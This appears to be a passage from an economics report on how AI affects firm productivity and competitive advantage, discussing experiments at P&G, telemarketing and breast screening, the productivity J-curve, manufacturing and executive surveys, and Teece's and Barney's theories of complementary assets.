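An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) comes closer to a four-cell test. Its second factor is teamwork, which the company already used to develop products. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science*, covers 791 professionals who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as an idea for a new product or package. The experiment randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

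Experts who didn't know how people had worked then rated the proposals. The table gives average quality in standard deviations, relative to one person without AI.

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 0 | 0.373 |
| **Team of two** | 0.245 | 0.392 |

AI raised average quality by 0.37 for a person working alone but by only 0.15 for a team. The interaction of −0.23 suggests that AI and teamwork were partial substitutes, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.55 to 0.10, which includes zero but makes strong complementarity unlikely.

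The content of the proposals suggests why. Without AI, R&D staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. AI could supply some of the perspective that a colleague from the other department normally provides. Among people who seldom worked on new products, AI raised quality by 0.32 and a teammate by only 0.02, although both estimates are imprecise.

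The results for outstanding proposals suggest the opposite. The share that reached the top tenth was 5.8% for individuals without AI, 7.7% for individuals with it, 9.5% for teams without it and 15% for teams with it. The gain with AI was 3.6 percentage points larger for teams than for individuals, which would make AI and teamwork complements. But only about 19 of the 126 teams with AI produced such a proposal, and the interval around that difference runs from about −6 to 14 points. The researchers also added this measure during the study. A company that needs a steady supply of decent ideas can take some guidance from the averages, but it can conclude very little from these results about how to produce a rare success.

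Everyone had to write five ideas and develop one, and people using AI were worse at choosing their best idea. Teams without AI did so about half the time, compared with 37% for people using AI, whether alone or in teams. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time. AI still led to better final proposals because the initial ideas were better. The researchers suggest that AI tends to agree with its users, while colleagues object. A firm might therefore do better to generate ideas with AI and choose among them in a meeting without it, though the experiment didn't test this.

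Evidence that AI substitutes for teamwork can be a reason to redesign work. Once P&G's staff had AI, a second person added only 0.02 to average quality, so the company could have the two professionals work separately and get two proposals. It shouldn't extend this to the whole development of a product, because the task lasted a day and the pairs worked over video. Staff with AI had received an hour of training and a set of recommended prompts, so the gains from AI include the effect of that preparation.

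### Replacing a teammate with an AI agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, tested replacing a human teammate with an AI agent. They randomly paired more than 2,000 people with either another person or an AI agent, and asked the pairs to create advertisements for a think tank. Like a human teammate, the agent could write and edit text, generate images and exchange messages. The pairs made about 11,000 advertisements.

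People working with an AI agent produced at least 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. A human pair has two workers, while a human–AI pair has one. If two people make 10 advertisements together, or 5 each, then a person with an agent who makes 50% more produces 7.5. This is fewer than the human pair makes, but it is cheaper if wages are the main cost. Two people, each with an agent, would make 15.

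The human–AI pairs wrote better text for the advertisements than the human pairs did, but made worse images. An obvious redesign would have the agent write the text and people make the images. This fits the pooled experiments, where dividing the work was associated with better results. Image models have since improved, so the best division of work for advertisements has probably changed.

Advertisements from human–AI pairs also resembled one another more. Whether this hurts a firm depends on how it uses the advertisements. Suppose a firm tests 10 and keeps the best. If their scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best will score about 65 on average. If AI raises the average to 53 but reduces the standard deviation to 6, the best will score only about 62. The AI-assisted set would be better for a firm that runs all 10 advertisements but worse for one that runs only the best.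 However, advertisements can be similar in content and still differ in quality. At P&G, the gap between people's best and worst ideas was about the same with AI as without it.

Ju and Aral's experiment compares teams of two people with teams of one person and an AI. It has no group of people working alone without AI, so it can't show how much either kind of partner adds. For a manager deciding whether to assign two people to a job, though, comparing the two kinds of team may be more useful than comparing either with a person working alone.

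### Giving AI the first part of a job

A firm can also have AI do the routine first part of a task and a person take over when the work gets harder. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with this arrangement at a telemarketing company. Salespeople normally made the first contact with customers and then tried to persuade those who were interested. In the redesigned process, AI found the interested customers and passed them to the salespeople. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so the AI was much worse at conversation than current models.

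When AI handled the opening, salespeople sold more and were better at answering questions that their training hadn't covered, which Jia and colleagues treat as a measure of creativity. The more skilled employees gained far more than the less skilled. In interviews, skilled employees said they used the harder conversations to work out new sales arguments. Less skilled employees improved their scripts only a little and found the work more unpleasant, because they now spent the day with serious customers whose questions they struggled to answer.

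The opposite happened among the customer-support agents, where beginners gained most. The two jobs are similar, but AI took over different parts of them. In customer support, it suggested answers to the customer's problem, which is where experts had been ahead. In telemarketing, it did the easy part and left people with the part that needs skill. Suppose a strong salesperson closes 10% of serious conversations and a weak one closes 4%. If AI frees enough time for each to have 20 such conversations a day instead of 10, the strong salesperson's daily sales rise from 1 to 2 and the weak one's from 0.4 to 0.8. The strong salesperson gains more sales, so AI complements skill even if nobody becomes more creative. A firm can therefore influence whether AI helps its experts or its beginners more by choosing which part of the job to automate.

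The experiment changed two things at once, because giving AI the first calls also turned the salespeople into specialists in persuasion. If the company had hired junior staff to make those calls instead, the salespeople might have improved just as much. In that case, the division of labour would explain the better conversations, and AI would only have made the first calls cheaper. This is plausible, since the supermarket cashiers worked harder at scanning when they no longer had to collect payment.

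### AI as a first reader of breast scans

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a redesigned process on a far larger scale and among highly skilled people. It used AI that analyses images, not generative AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results as *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity* in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to a process that began with AI. The AI rated each scan's risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk.

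Radiologists in the redesigned process detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard process, and raised no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, the number of readings fell by 44%. For every 100 scans, that means 112 readings instead of 200, about as many as if one radiologist read every scan and a second read only 12 of them.

The detection rate is the share of all cancers found by the next screening that were found at the first, so finding more slow-growing cancers raises it even if no dangerous ones are caught earlier. Suppose standard screening finds 74 cancers and another 26 come to light before the next round, a rate of 74%. A method that finds 20 more cancers, all of which would have stayed hidden until the next round, has a rate of 94 out of 120, or 78%, although the same 26 still appear between screenings. The number of cancers that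 appear between screenings is therefore a better guide to the benefit for patients. It was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that the new process is about as safe with much less work, and weaker evidence that it is safer.

The trial covers two of the four combinations of process and AI use, the old process without AI and the new process with it. If the hospitals had added AI but kept two radiologists for every scan, they might have found more cancers, but they couldn't have reduced the number of readings. If they had dropped the second reading without adding AI, they would have saved the same time but probably missed more cancers, which is why screening programmes use two readers. AI and the shorter process are therefore very likely complements in saving radiologists' time without losing accuracy, although the trial tested neither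 of these two alternatives.

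## Organisational capital and the delay before gains

A firm that redesigns its work pays for the change before it benefits. Economists often illustrate the delay with the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and productivity growth in manufacturing didn't rise sharply until the 1920s.

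In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, and a repair to the shaft could stop all of them. Many of the first factories to electrify used motors to turn the old shafts, which saved some power but left the layout unchanged. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order in which materials moved, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners often had good reason to wait, because a steam-powered building might have decades of use left.

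A technology can therefore spread for years before productivity rises. Most users have only a little of it at first, and they fit it into a workplace designed for something else. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth did not accelerate until the mid-1990s. Many articles have applied Solow's line to AI, including *Thousands of CEOs Say AI Had No Impact on Productivity*.

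The histories of electricity and computers don't show that AI will follow the same path. Economists retell them because both technologies succeeded, and they have less reason to retell the histories of technologies that disappointed people early and kept disappointing them.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of the delay as an accounting problem in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When staff spend time working out new procedures, they create organisational capital, meaning lasting firm-specific knowledge and routines that make production more efficient. The accounts record their wages as a cost but usually don't record the organisational capital as an asset.

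Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In the second year it moves 5 of them to redesigning its work around AI, so measured output falls to 95 units. In the third year those 5 return to production, and the new workflow lets all 100 workers produce 110 units in total. The table also shows output with the redesign counted as an investment, valued at the 5 units the firm gave up.

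| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers redesigning | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 110 | 110 |
| Output including the redesign | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Measured growth in productivity | | −5% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Growth including the redesign | | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In the second year the accounts show a fall in productivity, although the workers produced as much as before if their new workflow is counted as output. In the third year the accounts show growth of 15.8%, because they compare 110 with the second year's figure, which was too low. Measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point, in a J shape. Over the whole period the two errors cancel out, and both methods show total growth of 10%.

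Another overstatement lasts longer, and it affects total factor productivity (TFP), which economists often measure and which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. If the redesign were a machine, economists would count its services as an input. If such a machine would cost 1 unit a year to rent, then 1 of the extra 10 units is the return on an asset missing from the accounts, and only 9 reflect higher efficiency. If the redesign had been expensive enough to make the rent 10 units, the firm would be no more efficient than before, but the accounts would still show a 10% gain.

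The pattern also changes if the redesign never ends. A firm that permanently keeps 5 workers on redesign, perhaps because the AI tools change every year, has 95 workers producing 1.1 units each, or 104.5 units in total. Its measured growth eventually becomes accurate, but its measured output stays 5% below what it actually produces.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also applied their model to past investment, and found that unmeasured assets linked to software had substantial and continuing effects on measured productivity, while those linked to hardware had smaller effects. Imas suggests that AI may now be on the falling part of the curve.

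The accounting correction assumes that the redesign is worth what it cost. If the redesign fails, the firm returns to 100 units in the third year and gains nothing from the 5 units it gave up. In the second year, a firm whose redesign will succeed has the same accounts as one whose redesign will fail, so a fall in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow.

### Losses and later growth in American manufacturing

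McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about industrial AI, which can, for example, spot defects in photographs, schedule maintenance or guide robots. In 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, about 23% of plants used any of it.

The researchers combined their questions into an index of AI use and estimated the short-run effect on TFP in three ways:

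- Among plants that were otherwise similar in size, equipment, management and other technology, those one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.3% lower TFP.
- When the researchers followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, the same difference in AI use went with a loss of about 2%.
- An instrumental-variable estimate put the loss at 44%.

The instrument in the last estimate is whether a plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. McElheran and colleagues argue that, once they account for staff education and management practices, the answer affects productivity only through AI use. To support this, they looked at small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the barrier made no clear difference to AI use, and found that it made no clear difference to productivity either.

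The 44% estimate is still fragile. Because plants without the barrier scored only about 0.08 standard deviations higher on the AI index, the method scales up a productivity gap of just under 5% to a loss of 44%. It would magnify any unrelated difference between the plants in the same way. The estimate also applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, and these tended to have less digital information than average. The estimates of 1–2% are a better guide to the typical plant, while the 44% suggests that some poorly prepared plants lost a great deal.

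These losses seem to be more than an accounting problem. AI use led to more robots, fewer workers and larger stocks of half-finished goods, which are a sign of disrupted production. In the earlier example, the 95 workers still in production might make only 90 units because the new system kept interrupting them. Output would then fall to 95 even with the redesign counted, so correcting the accounts would not remove the loss.

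The losses were largest at older plants, with an instrumental-variable estimate of 68% for those at least 25 years old. These plants also gave up management practices that had helped them learn from frontline staff, such as reviewing performance figures with workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that losing these practices would by itself reduce TFP by about 32%, and conclude that this explains roughly half of the 68% loss. But percentage losses compound, so a plant that loses 32% must lose another 53% of what remains to be down 68%. On a log scale, where the losses can be added, the abandoned practices explain about a third of the total.

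The old plants did reorganise, but in ways that destroyed useful organisational capital. The claim about complementarity therefore needs a warning about harmful reorganisation as well as one about failing to reorganise. A factory manager would most want to know what would have happened if these plants had adopted AI and kept their old practices. The study doesn't show this, because plants chose both whether to adopt AI and whether to keep those practices.

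Losses were smaller at firms that were trying to enter new markets or launch new products, and at plants that make a few products in a continuous flow. Young firms may have gained from the start. Within large companies, plants that didn't use AI seemed to benefit when other plants in the same company did, so the loss at one plant may overstate the loss to the firm. The estimate of that benefit, 40% higher output per worker, comes from a similar instrument and should be treated with the same caution.

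Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster through 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over those four years, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker.

This is the rise that a J-curve predicts, but the comparison includes only firms that survived. Suppose 100 adopters have 100 workers each. If 10 firms close and the other 90 grow by 5%, total employment among the adopters falls by 5.5%, even though every survivor grew. The comparison is fair only if AI had no effect on which firms closed. The faster growth may also be only a recovery from earlier losses. A firm that loses 2% and then grows 2% more than its rivals is roughly back where it would have been. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell from their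 data when the total gains exceed the losses.

The results may not apply to a consulting firm that starts using generative AI. An analyst can try a chatbot on one report without stopping anyone else's work, whereas a fault on a production line can stop the whole line. The risk of disruption is greater when the firm hands whole workflows to AI agents and reassigns the people who used to do the work.

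### Tracing gains to organisational capital

Findings about more recent AI depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that data sets differ in whether they record the invention of AI or its use, and in whether they include AI that a firm buys or only what it builds itself. Two studies that measure different things can therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

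Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measure AI investment by the share of a firm's employees who have AI skills, from machine learning to generative AI and agents. Using 15 years of data on American public companies, they find that AI investment is associated with productivity growth in recent years but not in the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that between 2018 and 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker and 7.5 points more in total factor productivity, or roughly one extra percentage point a year.

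Babina and colleagues used workers' job descriptions to identify jobs that create organisational capital, and found that the productivity gains came from the AI jobs in this group. For example, an AI specialist would create organisational capital by building a system that records how the firm prices its contracts, because colleagues can use it for years, but would create little by answering individual requests for analysis. By their measure, 58% of AI jobs build organisational capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs hardly changed.

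This is the most direct evidence that AI's value depends on turning it into lasting routines. However, job descriptions show what someone is supposed to build, not whether the firm used it. Firms with ambitious managers may also both give AI specialists more lasting projects and grow faster for other reasons. Long reports that earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and pandemic shocks don't explain the results, which rules out several such reasons but not all.

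The timing also has two explanations. Under the J-curve, investments made before 2018 began to produce gains afterwards. But AI also became far more capable, so investment in it may have become more productive. A firm that hired many AI specialists in 2014 and few later should have gained after 2018 if the cause was delay, but not if it was better technology. Babina writes that the gains build gradually over several years, which gives some support to delay.

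The gains were also especially strong at firms that began with little organisational capital, which suggests that AI does not need a large existing stock of it. In the terms of the four-cell test, AI and the organisational capital a firm already had look more like substitutes, even though AI seems to work by creating more of that capital. One possible reason is that a firm with good records and procedures has less left to improve. This is somewhat encouraging for managers who think their firm is too disorganised to benefit from AI, provided they hire people to build lasting organisational capital.

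Most firms instead mainly buy AI subscriptions, which Baslandze and colleagues describe as renting intangible capital. A consulting firm that does this shouldn't expect the gains of a public company that employs its own AI specialists, either now or later.

### What executives have seen so far

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. About 69% of the firms used some kind of AI, but 89% of executives said that AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years.

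Executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. The researchers counted a change of more than 5% as 7.5%, a smaller change as 2.5%, and no change as zero. On this basis, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. Firms that don't use AI lower this average. If all of them reported no effect, about 84% of the firms that do use AI also reported none, and the average gain across all firms using AI was about 0.4%.

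These figures may be too low, because an executive who thinks AI has raised productivity by half a percent might well answer "no impact". If all 89% had really gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%. Executives also can't observe what their sales would have been without AI. Still, neither problem is likely to hide average gains as large as those found in task experiments, because an executive would probably notice a 15% rise in output per employee.

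Baslandze and colleagues also report gains in their smaller survey, with the largest in finance and highly skilled services. The two surveys' results are more similar than their summaries suggest, since the larger survey also found a gain, of 0.29%, and its British information and communications firms reported 0.8%.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times as much as in the last three. American executives expect 2.3%, while those in Germany and Australia expect 0.9%, though 60% of all executives expect no effect. Executives in these panels have been good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder. In Britain the forecast rose from 1.5% to 1.9% within a year, although most executives had yet to see any gain.

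### Euro-area firms

*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), covers about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70% of the firms used AI in December 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant. Most potential users had barely started, as with factory motors in 1899.

On average, firms that used AI were no more likely to report rising productivity than firms that didn't. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable impression by saying that AI adoption is positively associated with productivity, but that result comes from firms in information technology, communications, and research and development. In those sectors, even firms that used AI very rarely were more likely than non-users to report a recent gain, and heavy users were not significantly more likely to report one than rare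 users. Only heavy users were significantly more likely to expect further gains.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that firms in these sectors probably already have the skills, data and organisation that AI requires. That fits the complementarity claim, but the survey compares sectors, not firms with and without those complements. AI may simply be better at writing software than at running a building site. The finding about rare users also fits the claim poorly, since a firm only trying AI out has probably not reorganised around it. An ECB blog post from June 2026 says that intensive use is more likely to raise productivity. That may be true, but the sector's recent gains don't show it.

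The measure of productivity is rough because firms reported only whether turnover and staff numbers had risen, fallen or stayed the same, over periods as short as three months. Ferrando and colleagues counted productivity as rising if, for example, turnover rose and staff numbers didn't. They had to leave out firms where both rose, because they couldn't tell which rose more. A firm that used AI to increase turnover by 20% with 5% more staff would not appear in the results. Leaving out these firms could hide some of the best outcomes, because firms that use AI heavily also tend to expect to hire more.

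Other European studies find average gains, such as the 4% estimated from the European Investment Bank's survey. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the business association Eurochambres, also finds a positive relationship between AI and productivity, strongest for image recognition and process automation. These studies count different technologies as AI and measure productivity in money rather than by whether it rose or fell, so a European firm can't infer from them how much a chatbot would add.

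### What would count against a delayed gain

*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) accepts that firms may pay for training and reorganisation before they benefit, but warns against assuming a delayed gain whenever early performance is weak. That assumption can excuse any disappointing result. To make it testable, researchers have to specify which firms have invested, how much, and by when they should see a return.

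In the accounting version of the J-curve, unmeasured investment can hide a gain only as large as the investment itself. For a 5% gain to be hidden, a firm must be spending about 5% of its staff's time, or the same amount in consultants' fees, on improvements that its accounts leave out. That is two hours of a 40-hour week per employee. American employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only about 1.8 hours a week in total. People can redesign work without using AI, but a firm where few people spend any time on redesign has no large hidden gain. Disruption like that seen in factories could hide a larger gain, though managers should be able to see the disruption in backlogs and missed deadlines.

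Three other explanations fit the small gains reported so far. Each predicts something different about what should happen next.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Delay while firms build organisational capital | Firms that spent time on redesign gain after a few years, and firms that only bought the tool don't |
| Small true effects | Gains stay small even at firms that redesigned their work years ago |
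| Poor measurement | Direct measures of output and quality show gains that sales per employee miss |
| Little or poor use | Gains appear soon after staff use AI more or better, without any redesign |

Small true effects are plausible because most people still use AI for little of their work. If AI raises output by 30% during the 1.8 hours a week in which employees use it, the total gain is about 1.4%. This calculation does not rely on a J-curve, and its result happens to match the gain executives expect over the next three years. Forecasts of the gains for whole economies vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite one by the economist Daron Acemoglu of at most 0.66% in total over ten years, and another by Briggs and Kodnani of 1.5 percentage points a year.

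Poor measurement can hide AI's gains or exaggerate them. Sales per employee don't capture the improvement when a firm sells a better report at the old price, and they can rise even when the firm produces nothing more. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink. If 100 workers produce 100 units and the firm loses 10 workers who together produced 5, output per worker rises by nearly 6% although total output falls. Firms may hire less after adopting AI, as Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler's *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026) finds for small Danish adopters. Managers' statements are even weaker evidence. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors,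 but its effects aren't clear in the national figures.

Limited use is the simplest explanation of the typical firm's results so far, since most firms rent AI tools and their staff use them for an hour or two a week. The evidence for a delay before gains is stronger among factories that rebuilt their production around AI and public companies that hired specialists to build lasting systems. Even redesign doesn't always delay gains, since small startups that attended workshops on it earned more within a single accelerator programme.

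The argument for delay would be weaker if firms that had redesigned their work by 2024 were doing no better in 2028 than firms that had only bought subscriptions. It would also be weaker if both groups gained equally and at the same time, because better AI models would then be the more likely cause. Researchers would have to follow firms that closed as well as those that survived, and would need cases where something other than good management determined which firms redesigned their work. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, and if the average gain over the three years to early 2029 is still about 0.3%, the executives' forecast will have been wrong.

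A firm can apply the same discipline to its own redesign. Suppose it has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year, and it moves 5 of them to the redesign for a year. It gives up 5 units, and must produce at least 105 the following year to recover them by the end of that year. If output rises to only 100.5, recovering the lost output will take ten years, and the firm will almost certainly have replaced its AI tools before then. Managers who write down the gain they expect, and the date they expect it by, before they start will find it harder to move the date later.

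## Complementary assets and who captures the value

A firm can recover the output it gave up during a redesign and still earn no more than before, because rivals that make the same change may force it to cut prices. Whether it keeps the gain depends largely on its complementary assets, the other things it needs to profit from the technology.

An asset can be a complement in production without earning its owner anything extra. To earn a lasting return, it must also be hard for others to obtain. An AI tool is useless without electricity, for example, but every consulting firm can buy electricity on similar terms, so having it doesn't make one firm more profitable than its competitors.

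### Why inventors often lose the profit

The standard account comes from a 1986 paper by the economist David Teece. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, describes how the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and then left the business. The scanner was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI couldn't easily provide. General Electric and Technicare could, and they were able to copy the scanner once it was on sale.

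Teece's argument begins with how easily others can copy an innovation. A strong patent or a well-kept secret, such as the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, gives the inventor time to build or buy whatever else the business needs. Teece considers such protection the exception. Competitors can often design around a patent, and they can copy written knowledge more easily than skills that someone has to demonstrate.

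If copying is easy, it matters whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, a version of the product that becomes the standard. Until then, firms sell few units and compete mainly over designs, and a follower's improved version may become the standard instead of the inventor's. Afterwards they compete more on price and need manufacturing, distribution and service on a large scale. The profit then depends on who controls those assets, which Teece divides into three kinds:

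- Generic assets don't have to be tailored to the innovation. A maker of running shoes can use ordinary equipment for everything except the moulds for the soles.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping relied on trucks, but truck owners could cheaply switch to other loads.
- Cospecialised assets and the innovation depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and those shops needed the engine.

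Many suppliers offer generic assets, so an inventor can rent them on good terms. The owner of a scarce specialised or cospecialised asset can demand much more. If the innovation is easy to copy and one firm controls such an asset, that firm could in principle take all the profit.

EMI fits this argument, but Teece chose the case knowing how it ended. American regulation also shrank the market for scanners from 1977. That could explain why EMI's sales suffered, though not why General Electric overtook it.

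Teece wrote about inventors, but most firms use AI that someone else developed. The model's developer is then the inventor, and a consulting firm that uses the model may own the complementary assets. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) applies the argument to companies' use of AI, and *Going Headless?* (2026) sorts the assets of specialist AI firms into Teece's three kinds. Computing power is generic, because anyone can rent it. Private data about a field are specialised, because the AI could work with other data. Cospecialised assets give the AI's work legitimacy, and the AI lets their owner use them on a larger scale. A partner's authority to sign off client reports might be an example. Both papers apply Teece's theory without testing it.

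AI products may not have reached a dominant design, since firms are still moving from chatbots to agents. If they haven't, a firm takes a risk when it tailors its data or procedures closely to one product.

### Two consultancies with the same model

Suppose two consultancies sell equally good reports, and clients choose the cheaper one. Each report costs €10,000 in staff time. One firm also has a private archive of past projects, but its analysts rarely find what they need there, so the archive saves only €500 per report. Both firms then rent the same AI model for a negligible fee. The model saves each firm €3,000 per report. It can also search the archive, which raises the archive's saving from €500 to €1,500.

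The firm with the archive can win clients by charging just under its rival's cost. The table rounds its price up to that cost.

| | Cost with archive | Rival's cost | Price | Archive owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €9,500 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €500 |
| Both firms rent the model | €5,500 | €7,000 | €7,000 | €1,500 |
| Rival builds an equally good archive | €5,500 | €5,500 | €5,500 | €0 |
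| Better model makes the archive unnecessary | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €0 |

When both firms rent the model, clients get the €3,000 that both firms save, and the archive owner keeps only the €1,500 that its rival can't match. AI saves €4,000 with the archive and €3,000 without it, so the two are complements in production. If the rival builds its own archive, AI and archives are still complements, but clients receive the whole gain. If a better model makes the archive unnecessary, both the complementarity and the owner's profit disappear.

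Price cuts like these can also hide productivity gains. If the rival keeps winning some work by charging only the cost of its staff time, its price per report falls from €10,000 to €7,000 when AI cuts the time each report takes by 30%. Its sales per hour worked don't change. An executive at this firm would be right to say that AI has had no effect on sales per employee, as most executives in the international survey did.

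How long the archive's advantage lasts determines whether it is worth investing in. Suppose its owner writes 240 reports a year and must spend €300,000 to make the archive searchable by AI. The searchable archive then earns the owner an extra €1,000 per report, or €240,000 a year. If the rival takes three years to catch up, the owner gains €420,000 after costs, but if it takes one year, the owner loses €60,000. The owner may have to spend the money anyway, because without a searchable archive its reports would cost €6,500 each and a rival that had one could undercut it. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, the strategy scholar Jay Barney similarly predicts that every firm will have to respond to AI and that none will gain an advantage from AI itself.

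The archive owner may also have to share its €1,500. If only one partner understands the old projects and could join the rival, that partner can ask for a raise. If only one AI supplier has a model that can search the archive, that supplier can charge more. Competition among AI suppliers therefore protects the archive owner's profit.

Client relationships can also be the scarce asset that protects profits. If clients trust their consultancy and seldom switch, even the firm without an archive can keep part of the €3,000 saving for a while.

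### What two theories of strategy predict

The resource-based view attributes lasting differences in profit between firms to differences in what they have and know. *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage* (Peteraf, 1993) gives four necessary conditions for a lasting advantage. A firm's resources must be better than its rivals', and rivals must be unable to copy or replace them. The resources must also be worth more to this firm than to others, so that nobody bids them away, and the firm must have obtained them for less than they turned out to be worth. If every firm can rent the same AI model, the model fails the first condition and gives no firm a lasting advantage. The archive can meet all four for as long as nobody can reproduce what it does.

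Dynamic capabilities theory puts more weight on how firms change. Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997), in *Dynamic capabilities and strategic management*, trace advantage in fast-moving industries to how a firm coordinates and combines its resources, which depends on its assets and history. Teece and colleagues write that what makes a firm distinctive "cannot be bought and sold short of buying the firm itself". If every firm can rent the same AI model, the theory implies an advantage for firms that reorganise quickly each time the models improve, even if each advantage is brief. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* illustrates the difference from Teece's earlier argument with the example of a distribution network, which may help a firm sell one invention without helping it organise around the next. The theory is hard to test because researchers are tempted to call a firm capable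 only after it has succeeded. They need evidence of the capability from before the new technology arrived.

### Whether remote work prepared firms for AI

Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, looks for such a sign in firms' use of remote work during the pandemic, using nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. Firms with a 10 percentage point higher share of remote jobs in their 2021–2022 advertisements had a 0.4 point higher share of advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024. Between occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

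Firms that like new technology may adopt both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore uses an instrumental variable, the pressure on a firm to offer remote work because other employers in its labour markets do. Those labour markets may also have more people with AI skills, which would make the estimate too high, so Schubert controls for each firm's earlier technology hiring and for how much AI could help with its work. Using long commuting times as the source of pressure leads to similar conclusions.

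Schubert's explanation is that remote work made firms invest in digital systems and hire technical and managerial staff, who then made it easier to adopt AI. In calls with investors, companies mentioned some of the same investments, such as data systems, in connection with both remote work and AI. This is evidence that earlier investments ease later ones, as the theory of dynamic capabilities predicts.

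Remote work increased AI hiring much more at firms with return-to-office rules, which Schubert takes as a sign that remote work had gone badly there. These firms may also have turned to AI to solve problems that remote work had caused, which doesn't require them to be especially good at adopting technology.

Job advertisements show that a firm is investing in AI capability, but the firm could hire many AI specialists and earn nothing extra from their work. Schubert suggests that early differences may turn into lasting productivity gaps, but the study doesn't measure productivity or profit.

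### How cheap AI can erode an advantage

In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Wingate, Burns and Barney argue that a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to a firm and hard to copy, and that AI meets only the first condition. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) also argues that access to the technology can't set a firm apart, and attributes advantage to how widely and responsibly employees use it.

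Wingate, Burns and Barney also expect private data to lose value. Artificial training data are improving, and general models can increasingly take on specialised tasks with few examples. If a model needs 50 past projects instead of 5,000 to produce a good report, many small consultancies can supply them. A rival doesn't need a firm's archive if its model can do the same job without one. Barney's earlier article, *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, listed this kind of substitutability among the things that determine whether a resource gives a lasting advantage.

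Skilled staff can stop being a competitive advantage in the same way. The customer-support assistant, for example, helped new agents catch up with experienced ones much sooner. A company that won customers because its agents were more experienced would lose some of that lead if its rivals bought a similar tool.

Barney and Reeves conclude that generative AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to create one. They add that it may increase the value of an advantage that rivals can't reproduce with AI. The archive became more valuable in this way when both consultancies first rented the model.

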